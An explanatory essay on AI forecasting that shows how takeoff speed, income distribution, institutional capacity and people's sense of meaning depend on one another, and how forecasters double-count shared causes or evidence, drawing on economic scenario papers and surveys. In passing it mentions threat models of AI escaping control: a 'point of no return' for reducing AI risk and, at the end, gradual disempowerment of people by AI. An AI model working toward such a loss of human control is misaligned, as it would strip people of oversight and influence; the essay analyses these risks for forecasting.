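# Dependence between takeoff speed, income distribution, institutions and meaning in AI forecasts, and how to avoid double-counting

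## The four variables and what it means for them to depend on each other

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover how fast AI systems improve, who receives the income those systems generate, how well governments respond, and whether people still find their lives meaningful. These four variables influence one another and share causes, so a forecaster who treats them as independent can count one cause, or one source of information, several times. Avoiding this double-counting requires a little probability theory and careful definitions.

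*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Income distribution* is how income is divided among people, and between workers and owners of capital. *Institutional capacity* is the ability of governments and other bodies to decide, tax, regulate and deliver in time. *Sense of meaning* is people's judgement that their lives have purpose and worth, which is distinct from their income or satisfaction with life.

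Suppose a forecaster gives each of four risks a 30% probability: fast takeoff, concentrated income, failing institutions and loss of meaning. (The probabilities in this and the other worked examples are invented for illustration.) If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But if a fast takeoff would cause the other three, and nothing else would, then the list contains one risk and three of its consequences, and the chance that at least one comes true is only 30%. The true probability is probably somewhere between, but the forecaster can't work it out from the list alone.

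Published lists of AI risks raise the same problem. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay whose risks Quartz sorted into five groups: autonomous AI, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, economic disruption, and indirect cultural, psychological and social changes that arrive faster than norms can form. The last group is defined partly by speed, so some of its risk would go away if the technology slowed down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei also thought it unclear whether social and political systems are ready for the power that AI will bring. That doubt bears on most of the five groups at once. A list like this works well for sorting remedies, but it causes problems when someone attaches a probability to each group and combines the numbers.

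### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

The forecaster's 30% for concentrated income is a *marginal probability*: the probability of one event, whatever happens to the others. A *joint probability* is the probability that several events all happen. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. One formula connects them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

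Suppose fast takeoff and concentrated income each have a 30% probability. If they are independent, learning that takeoff will be fast leaves the probability of concentrated income at 30%, and both happen with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always coincide, learning that takeoff will be fast makes concentrated income certain, and both happen with probability 0.3 × 1 = 30%. If they exclude each other, the probability of both is zero. The marginal probabilities are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the joint probability.

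Now suppose that concentrated income has a 60% probability given a fast takeoff. The joint probability is then 18%. Since the marginal probability of concentrated income is still 30%, the remaining 12 points must fall in the 70% of cases without a fast takeoff, which makes the conditional probability there about 17%. A forecaster who learns whether takeoff is fast would therefore move from 30% to either 60% or about 17%. *Dependence* means that learning one variable changes the probabilities of another. *Correlation* is one numerical measure of dependence, running from −1 to 1. It is 0.43 in this example, compared with 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always coincide.

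Dependence is mutual even when only one variable affects the other. In the example, learning that income has become concentrated raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 60%, even if the concentration did not cause the takeoff.

Two events can also be dependent when neither influences the other. A *common cause* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together. Suppose a fast takeoff again has a probability of 30% and is the only link between concentrated income and failing institutions. Each of these has a probability of 65% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is not, so the marginal probability of each is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 30%, as before. The probability of both is 0.3 × 0.65² + 0.7 × 0.15², or about 14%, which is more than one and a half times the 9% that comes from multiplying the marginal probabilities.

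The same numbers illustrate *conditional independence*, which holds when, once a third variable is known, learning the value of one variable does not change the probabilities for the other. A forecaster who knows only that income has become concentrated should raise her probability of failing institutions from 30% to about 48%, because concentrated income makes it more likely that takeoff was fast. If she already knows that takeoff was fast, her probability is 65%, and learning that income is concentrated does not change it.

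Two variables can share a cause and still be only loosely connected. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo treats faster world economic growth and an AI "point of no return" (when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk) as two effects of advancing AI capabilities. But different capabilities may produce the two effects, and with different delays, so they could come years apart and in either order. He compares extrapolating economic output to predict AI with extrapolating global temperature to predict fossil fuel consumption.

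A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. For example, a fast takeoff might lower wages, and lower wages might weaken people's sense of meaning. If that is the only route, knowing the speed of takeoff doesn't help predict meaning once wages are known. This is conditional independence again, and it makes mediators hard to distinguish from common causes in data. Interventions can reveal the difference, because a programme that replaces lost wages would protect people's sense of meaning if income is the mediator, but not if a fast takeoff damages income and meaning by separate routes.

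### Two kinds of double-counting

One mistake is to treat dependent events as independent when computing the probability of a scenario. Suppose fast takeoff and concentrated income each have a 30% probability and always occur together. The probability of both is then 30%, but a forecaster who multiplies 30% by 30% gets 9%, because she has discounted the scenario twice for the same doubt, that takeoff may not be fast. The probability of at least one is also 30%, but assuming independence gives her 51%. Ignoring dependence can therefore make a forecast too gloomy or too mild, depending on which question the forecaster is answering.

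The other mistake is to treat dependent evidence as independent when updating. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Updating means multiplying the odds by this ratio. Suppose someone puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. She reads a bullish forecast from an AI company and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds to 9 to 7, or 56%. She then reads that the company is building huge data centres and gives this a ratio of 3 too, which moves the odds to 27 to 7, or 79%.

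That second step is legitimate only if the spending gives her information that the forecast did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it does. The firms that invest most in AI are often the ones with the most aggressive timelines, so forecasts and spending reinforce each other without being independent confirmation. Firms may also spend because they fear falling behind a competitor. If the company is spending only because of the belief it has already announced, the likelihood ratio of the spending given the announcement is 1, and the forecaster should have stayed at 56%.

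This mistake is easy to make despite that warning. In a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, Sarma and colleagues also describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and say that their shared move towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. Yet they report that prediction markets often shift after major model releases, and that repeated surveys pick up experts' reactions to such releases. One release can therefore move both, so the agreement among the methods is still evidence, but weaker evidence than their number suggests.

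The two mistakes can occur separately. A forecaster might carefully work out every conditional probability in her scenario but start from a mistaken belief about takeoff because she read about one company announcement in three newspapers and counted it as three pieces of evidence.

### Measuring takeoff speed

Each variable needs a measure before any of this arithmetic can be done, and the choice of measure can matter more than everything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines.

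One way to measure takeoff speed is to time the interval between two capability milestones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition AI Impacts sets out, measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones that are closer together. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group measures from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and estimates that this will take 1.5 years. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures an earlier interval, from AI that is below human level but already hugely influential to human-level AI. A takeoff could therefore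 be fast on Davidson's measure and slow on Bostrom's.

The 1.5-year estimate assumes full speed, which in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* means that a lab keeps to its usual allocation of computing power and faces no regulation. The estimate is therefore conditional on institutions not intervening. A forecaster who copies it into her marginal distribution has made an assumption about institutional capacity before estimating that variable.

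Capability milestones are also hard for outsiders to observe, because the crucial events may happen inside a laboratory, and even insiders may struggle to verify broad ability with tests. Economic growth is easier to observe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Even this slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary economic standards, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that separates AI capability from adoption, found that economists expected US growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

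If those economists are right, a forecaster who watches only output could miss a takeoff. In one scenario Kokotajlo describes, a government gathers the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. In his opposite scenario, technologies wait years for deployment while AI research visibly advances. They are then all deployed together, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300%.

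Weighting by share of the economy produces a similar illusion. While AI accounts for 1% of the economy, a doubling of that part adds only one percentage point to growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady technical progress can therefore barely show in output figures until shortly before AI dominates them. Growth also depends on adoption, which approval rules, liability law and public opposition can hold back. A takeoff that looks slow in GDP growth may therefore reflect cautious regulation rather than slow technical progress. Sarma and colleagues report that historians of American manufacturing found productivity gains from electricity trailed its first adoption by two to four decades, though they caution that software spreads far more easily.

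Many surveys use a third quantity, the *pace of AI progress*, which is how far AI capabilities advance by a stated date. It is a useful stand-in because people can judge it against concrete descriptions, but it doesn't measure how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. AI could reach human level by 2030 and take twenty years to go far beyond it, or reach it in 2060 and go far beyond it within months.

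### Measuring distribution, institutions and meaning

The *labour share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers, measures how income is divided between work and ownership. It counts a chief executive's salary together with a cleaner's wages, and it leaves out the profits that reach workers through their pension funds. The share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households, which Karger and colleagues use, measures concentration at the top. Wealth includes the market value of company shares, so this measure can jump because investors expect AI profits that no company has yet made. It then reflects beliefs about takeoff as much as it reflects distribution.

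Median income measures the income of the household in the middle, so it misses changes at both ends. It can also rise while the labour share falls. Suppose output grows by 50% and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Total pay rises by a quarter, from 60% of the original output to 75% (1.5 × 50%). With the same growth, total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 40%. A forecaster who predicts concentrated income therefore has to decide whether she means that workers will get a smaller share of output or that they will be poorer.

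Institutional capacity is harder to measure. Governance indices, such as the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, combine surveys and expert ratings into scores for qualities such as government effectiveness. They cover many countries but rely heavily on perceptions, and raters may think well of a government because its economy is thriving. Tax revenue as a share of GDP is less subjective, but a low figure can reflect a choice to tax lightly as well as an inability to collect. Delivery capacity is more specific. It can be measured by how many months pass between a decision to pay a new benefit and the first payment, or by the proportion of its legal deadlines an agency meets, but it doesn't include whether the decision was a good one.

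Forecasters usually worry about whether institutions will act *in time*, a judgment that already includes takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues recount that the International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year because capabilities had advanced. The same people working at the same rate would have seemed adequate in a slower field. Forecasters can keep the two variables separate by first measuring in months how long institutions take to respond, then comparing that with the speed of AI.

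The direct way to measure sense of meaning is a purpose scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "My life has a clear direction." The answers depend on wording and culture, and few countries have long series of them. The Cantril ladder has far more data, but it measures life satisfaction. Interviewers ask people to place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to the best. Someone with a generous income and nothing worthwhile to do might choose a high step, and a forecast about meaning in a rich, automated economy has to capture such cases. A forecaster short of data may use employment instead, on the theory that people find purpose in work, but she has then assumed the link between jobs and meaning that she was supposed to estimate.

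### Overlap by definition

Some of the dependence between two variables comes from the way the forecaster has defined them. Suppose she measures takeoff speed by GDP growth and income distribution by total wages. Arithmetic ties the two together:

total wages = labour share × output

For small changes, the percentage growth of total wages is roughly that of the labour share plus that of output, so wage growth already includes output growth. If the labour share and output moved independently, and their growth rates varied equally from year to year, wage growth and output growth would still have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. This correlation would contain no information about whether growth changes how income is divided, even though it would look like strong evidence that faster growth helps workers. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between labour share growth and output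 growth would be zero, so any correlation between them in real data would be worth explaining.

A rule for spotting such ties is to write out each measure as a formula, in words if need be, and look for an ingredient that appears in two of them. Then ask whether a change in that ingredient would move both measures even if nobody's behaviour changed in response. If it would, at least part of the link is bookkeeping. The forecaster can swap one measure for another, or keep both and enter the shared ingredient once, as a variable of its own. Phrases such as "keeps up", "too fast" and "in time" count as ingredients. The rule turns up several ties among the candidates:

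| Measures that overlap | Shared ingredient | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth and total wages | Output | Replace total wages with the labour share |
| Takeoff speed and "institutions keep up" | Speed of AI | Measure the response in months |
| Median income after tax and benefits, and delivery of benefits | Government payments | Use median income before tax and benefits |
| Labour share and tax revenue as a share of GDP | Workers' pay | Use a measure of delivery in place of revenue |
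| Total wages and employment as a stand-in for meaning | Number of people in work | Use a purpose scale |

The tie between labour share and tax revenue is the least obvious of these. Suppose a government taxes pay at 30% and profits at 15%. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 24% of national income. If the labour share falls to 50%, it collects 22.5%, with the same laws and tax inspectors. A forecaster who treats the fall in labour share as evidence of concentrated income, and the fall in revenue as evidence of failing institutions, counts the same change twice. The lost revenue may well go on to weaken the government, but that is a causal claim that could be false and needs its own evidence.

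Using the labour share instead of total wages does not remove all the overlap. The labour share is measured as a fraction of output, so if statisticians overestimate output, measured growth is too high and the measured labour share is too low. This is usually a much smaller problem than the overlap from using total wages.

With suitable measures, the forecaster can restate her four risks as yes-or-no events. The following examples are for the United States and use invented thresholds. Takeoff is fast if, by 2040, AI has gone from automating software engineering to dominating top experts in less than two years. Income is concentrated if the labour share in 2040 is at least ten percentage points below its 2025 level. Institutions are failing if federal agencies miss more than half of their legal deadlines on AI and income support in the five years to 2040. Meaning is lost if the share of adults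 who say their life has a purpose is ten points lower in 2040 than in 2025. All four events use the same country and final year, because a joint probability has no clear meaning when one event concerns American incomes in 2040 and another concerns the world's governments at some unstated time.

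## How the speed of AI progress affects wages, profits and wealth

A forecaster who links fast takeoff with concentrated income needs to explain how AI changes what workers and owners of capital receive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out how American output, wages and jobs would change by 2030 in scenarios that vary the pace of AI progress and how widely firms adopt it. The scenarios don't measure takeoff speed, because the model doesn't identify when AI reaches human level.

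The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper models. The authors used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant, and took some of their starting values from records of how people use it. They say the views are their own. Anthropic has a reason to publicise large effects from AI because its investors expect them, though in one of the three scenarios AI barely changes the economy. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how likely rapid progress is, and have no grounds for assigning each scenario a one-third probability.

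### From tasks to pay

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms combine these tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, they use only about 5% more of it. Spending on that task falls, and a larger share of spending goes to tasks that remain expensive, such as bathing hospital patients, which people still have to do.

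In this model, either a worker or capital (machines, software and computing power) performs each task, whichever is cheaper. AI can make a worker more productive at a task (augmentation) or let capital do the task alone (automation). Assuming the cost saving is the same either way, the share of work that AI automates doesn't affect the productivity gain for the whole economy, but it does affect how that gain is divided.

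In the middle of the three scenarios, AI can affect 30% of the tasks that people did before AI. Firms use it on 40% of the occasions when those tasks come up, and it raises productivity by 57% each time. The gain for the whole economy is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

where 0.6 is the labour share before AI and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. If firms could rent unlimited extra capital at the old price, the whole gain would go to workers and wages would rise by about 5.4%, which is 3.2% divided by the labour share. But data centres and machines take time to build. The authors assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the price of renting it. In this scenario AI pushes the rental price up by 4.6%. Each 1% of that takes about two thirds of 1% off wages, so wages end up only about 2% higher.

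The labour share falls because automating a task moves its whole wage bill to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little. In the middle scenario, AI performs 12% of the tasks people used to do and does three quarters of that work alone, so workers would lose 9% of their tasks. One new human task appears for every four that AI automates, which cuts the loss to 6.75%. Workers then recover about 2% because spending shifts towards the tasks that remain human, and lose about 1.5% because capital becomes more expensive. Altogether, the labour share falls by about 6% of its value, from 60% of income to roughly 56%.

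In the model, workers displaced by AI also have to find new jobs. Occupations are divided into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62% of workers, and only their tasks are exposed to AI. The other group includes builders, electricians and cleaners. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, people have to move into the second group, where a richer economy needs more workers. The move is slow because a software engineer can't immediately become an electrician. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, closing only half of the gap to their market-clearing level in a year, and firms lay people off while wages are above that level.

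### Three scenarios for 2030

The table gives the main inputs and results. It compares GDP, wages and capital income with those in an economy without AI, where GDP grows by 2% a year, workers receive 60% of income and unemployment is 3.8%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
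| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
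| Total wages | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Displaced workers also find it harder to change occupation in the substantial and extreme scenarios. In normal times, an hour that an unemployed cognitive worker spends looking for a job outside her field is worth 17% of an hour spent looking within it. The authors lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. They have little evidence for these figures, since AI hasn't yet displaced many people.

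Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario it falls by almost fifteen points.

In the extreme scenario, total wages are almost the same as they would be without AI, because the labour share is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. All of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The average wage of people who still have jobs rises by 9.7%, but higher unemployment cancels nearly all of the effect on total wages. Total pay falls by 31% in cognitive occupations and rises by nearly the same amount of money in the others.

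Faster progress therefore makes concentrated income much more likely if the forecaster measures concentration by the labour share, but the three scenarios show no link between speed and concentration if she measures it by falling total wages. The running example uses a ten-point fall in the labour share by 2040 as its threshold, and only the extreme scenario has a fall that large by 2030.

### Why the results move together

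In the extreme scenario, the labour share collapses, cognitive wages fall, unemployment triples and profits soar. One set of inputs produces all four results, so they are not separate reasons to expect trouble. If the inputs are wrong, all four results are wrong.

Part of the pattern comes from the accounting link between wages, output and the labour share. Other results are alternative forms of the same loss. When AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, their pay falls, some lose their jobs, or both, depending on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of adjustment. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay is 42% lower and 2.6% of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay is 2.8% higher and 24% are unemployed. Combining the 42% pay cut with the 24% unemployment rate in one forecast would therefore count the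 same loss twice.

These reruns also show that the sign of a dependence can change with what the forecaster is unsure about. If she doesn't know which of the three scenarios will happen, low cognitive wages and high unemployment go together. If she knows the extreme scenario will happen but doesn't know how rigid wages are, low cognitive wages make high unemployment less likely.

The authors' choice of inputs creates more of the pattern. Going from the modest to the extreme scenario, they raise AI's reach, adoption and productivity gains, which together measure how fast AI advances through the economy. They also raise the share of AI work done without a person and cut the number of new human tasks, which they describe as making AI more disruptive. The paper's equations make it possible to separate the two changes. Its closed-form solution, which leaves out unemployment, gives these labour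 shares for 2030 when the inputs are mixed:

| | Modest disruption | Extreme disruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest reach, adoption and gains** | 59% | 58% |
| **Extreme reach, adoption and gains** | 57% | 45% |

Faster progress lowers labour's share of income by about two percentage points if AI mostly assists people and creates new work for them, and by about thirteen if it does neither. The effect of speed on distribution therefore depends on how AI is used. To estimate the probability of concentrated income given rapid progress, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the second case is when progress is rapid.

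There are reasons to think more capable AI would make the disruptive scenarios more likely. It needs less supervision, and about half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use by businesses that connect to Claude through software. But the link between capability and disruption is an assumption of the scenarios, not a result of the model.

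The authors also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects on work, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and a labour share of 57.2%, close to the substantial scenario. This is only weak confirmation of that scenario, because the respondents didn't estimate GDP or the labour share themselves, and the authors used the scenario's own values for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital. The survey does add some information about the inputs. The median respondent expected AI to reach 44% of tasks, compared with 30% in the substantial scenario, but expected it to do only about half of its work alone.

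Other forecasts depend just as heavily on their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula with different values and reach very different conclusions.

### When faster progress doesn't mean more inequality

The supply of capital has the largest effect on whether workers gain. Korinek and colleagues varied it while holding the extreme scenario's other inputs fixed. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI. If it grows by 3%, their central value, the average wage is 9.7% higher. If firms can get any amount of capital at the old price, it is 30.1% higher. But in this model even unlimited capital doesn't restore the labour share, which rises only from 41%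 to 49% over the same range and remains eleven percentage points below where it started.

Evidence about how easily capital expands is mixed. The authors chose a fairly high value, arguing that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it from around the world. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, reports that people in the industry expect global AI investment to grow from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, reports that prices have climbed for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres. When a boom makes its inputs more expensive, people who already own those inputs earn higher returns. Fast progress may therefore produce more inequality than the same progress spread over twenty years,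 because the slower pace would give construction time to catch up.

Tasks that only people can do also protect workers, since spending shifts towards those tasks as everything else gets cheaper. How long this protection lasts depends on whether any essential task still requires people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine this question over the long run in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their framework, output requires physical capital (including computers and robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI software can supply.

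In the first scenario, AI is a tool that people must operate. Income from AI rises at first, and inequality rises with it because few people own AI companies. But software multiplies much faster than people do, so human work becomes relatively scarce, AI's share of income shrinks towards zero and inequality falls back towards its old level. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, the eventual result is the same, although output rises further and high inequality may last longer.

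Inequality stays high if AI can do every essential task. Human work is then no longer scarce, and the supply of computers and robots limits the economy instead. The share of income going to physical capital approaches 100%, and income becomes as unequal as the ownership of that capital. Inequality may exceed this level for a while, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general.

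These are theoretical limits with no dates attached, and they assume that, without new policies, each kind of income stays as concentrated as it is now. They still matter for a forecast with a fixed end date. If income concentration rises and then falls over the twenty years from 2030, income will probably be concentrated in 2040 and much less so in 2050, so forecasts for those two years would differ even if they assumed the same speed of AI progress. Slower progress might delay the peak until after 2040, and a forecaster who looked only at that year could mistake the delay for a lasting benefit.

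### Who owns the capital

A fall in the labour share makes incomes more unequal only if the owners of capital are richer than workers, as they are at present. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. They give figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

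An example with invented figures shows how much ownership matters. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 70% of capital and earn 30% of wages. They receive 46% of all income when the labour share is 60%, and 52% when it falls to 45%, as in the extreme scenario. Suppose the state then puts a third of all capital into a fund that everyone owns equally. The richest tenth now own 50% of capital and, with the labour share still at 45%, receive 41% of income, less than they had before the labour share fell.

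Growiec and colleagues call such a scheme universal basic capital, and they consider it the most dependable of the policies they review because it changes who owns the scarce factor. A universal basic income funded by a tax on capital does not change ownership, but it can also permanently reduce income inequality, provided the payments rise with capital income. A tax on the use of AI models would help in the short run, but its effect fades in all of their scenarios because income from software eventually becomes a negligible part of the economy.

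Redistribution on this scale would be expensive but affordable. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Whether governments would be willing to make such a transfer may depend on how concentrated income has become.

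Growiec and colleagues point out that if the profits from AI go to foreign owners, inequality within a country can fall while the country gets poorer. A forecaster who measured only domestic inequality would record this as an improvement.

Wealth can also change long before wages do. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the AI boom's effect on the American economy so far. Building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. These estimates leave out any gains in productivity, which Furman considers small and debatable so far. Carollo and colleagues likewise find only small effects on jobs and productivity. Because share ownership is so concentrated, rising share prices have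 probably already made wealth more unequal, although AI has hardly changed wages.

Furman warns that if the stock market lost its gains, much of the recent growth could disappear too. A crash would reduce wealth inequality but put people out of work, so the two measures of distribution would move in opposite directions.

### Fast capabilities and slow growth

Several economists accept that AI is advancing quickly but doubt that the economy will change as quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". They note that the Anthropic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

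Other work suggests several places where the link from capabilities to growth could break:

- AI may improve mainly at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the abilities that speed up the development of AI from those that produce everything else. The first can accelerate on their own without a matching acceleration in economic output.
- Essential tasks may lag behind. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, rapid progress at some tasks can't sustain the growth of the whole economy while others that it depends on improve slowly.
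- Teams of people may keep their advantage for longer than a comparison with individuals would suggest. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people have different strengths and can cover for one another, whereas copies of one AI system share the same weaknesses. A human team can therefore beat an AI that is more competent than its members.

In the model behind the teamwork argument, the economy can tip suddenly towards a single giant AI firm once AI becomes good enough at coordination. Before that point, AI would progress rapidly while the economy changed little, so a forecaster who extrapolated from data from that period would wrongly conclude that AI progress and economic change are nearly independent.

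Not everyone expects a long lag. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth surged more easily than they had expected in a model that the research group Epoch AI built to combine the views of economists and AI developers. A RAND analysis gives an intermediate estimate. It finds that growth would average 3.8 percentage points a year higher if autonomous AI could replace people completely than if AI only assisted them. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that the AI is safe and that firms deploy it successfully. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, it would bring growth to 5.8% a year, well below 10%.

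The sceptics' case is strong for the next few years. Growth of 15% by 2030 would require firms to hand over much of their cognitive work to AI in less than four years, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But the sceptics are not independent of the model, or of one another. Moll commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper, whose treatment of capital comes from his earlier research. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also expects only modest effects on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A forecaster shouldn't count the extreme scenario as Jones's prediction and then count his scepticism as a second opinion.

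If Moll and Imas are right, a fast takeoff predicts concentrated income less strongly than the extreme scenario suggests. AI could outperform top experts within two years of automating software engineering while most firms have barely begun to use it. Growth of 4–5% is slightly below the 5.4% in the substantial scenario, where the labour share falls by only four percentage points by 2030.

That doesn't make a large fall in the labour share by 2040 unlikely. If the share kept dropping by one point a year, which is an extrapolation rather than a model result, it would be ten points down by about 2036. Slow growth can also be very unequal. Korinek and colleagues give an example that combines the reach, adoption and productivity gains of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and a tight supply of capital. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total wages are lower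 by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the economy's gain. Economists call this "so-so automation", where AI is good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer. The objection to double-digit growth therefore weakens only one of the reasons to expect faster AI progress to increase inequality.

### Dependencies the model can't supply

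The model leaves out political responses to rising unemployment, such as higher taxes, new benefits or restrictions on AI. It therefore can't provide the probability that institutions fail given rapid progress, or the probability that income stays concentrated given that institutions work. The labour shares in its scenarios describe income before any new policy. A forecaster who means income after redistribution needs to add the effect of policy, and one who means income before redistribution should avoid later treating the same figures as evidence that governments failed to act.

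It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why the authors stop at 2030. The 33.6% wage gain outside cognitive work in the extreme scenario depends on AI not doing physical tasks. If rapid progress in AI also produced capable robots, builders and cleaners would lose some of that gain in the scenarios where it is largest. The model would then understate how strongly speed and inequality are correlated.

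All workers in each of the two groups earn the same wage, and a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns what other electricians earn. The results therefore can't show how much household income inequality would rise, which regions or age groups would suffer, or who owns the capital that gains so much. They also don't show how people would feel about losing an occupation, so they provide no direct link to people's sense of meaning.

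Two feedbacks missing from the model could make bad outcomes cluster more than they do in the scenarios. Displaced workers would spend less, which could put other people out of work, but the model doesn't include this fall in demand. It also doesn't let faster research speed up automation. The authors put any gains from AI that improves itself directly into the productivity inputs, and they say their estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists this among the criticisms from outside economists that remain open. Some reviewers also thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

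The running example ends in 2040, ten years after the model stops. For that decade, a forecaster has the long-run theory of Growiec and colleagues, which has no dates, and the growth rates of Moll and Imas, which don't directly measure the labour share. She can use the Anthropic scenarios to judge how far the labour share might fall for a given use of AI by 2030, but she has to estimate the conditional probability for 2040 herself.

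## How institutions and the sense of meaning respond to speed and inequality

A joint forecast also needs to include how speed and inequality affect institutions and the sense of meaning, though the Anthropic scenarios leave this out. The evidence for these links is weaker than for the economic link. Most of it is argument and historical analogy, and the best experiment took place in refugee camps. Even so, leaving a link out amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

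### Rapid change and the response to it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a long series of small improvements in AI could take away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. Part of their argument is about slow regulation. An employer who hires a person must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social contributions, but few equivalent rules or costs apply to AI systems. Until legislators close this gap, firms have an extra reason to automate. Slow legislation would then shift income towards the owners of capital.

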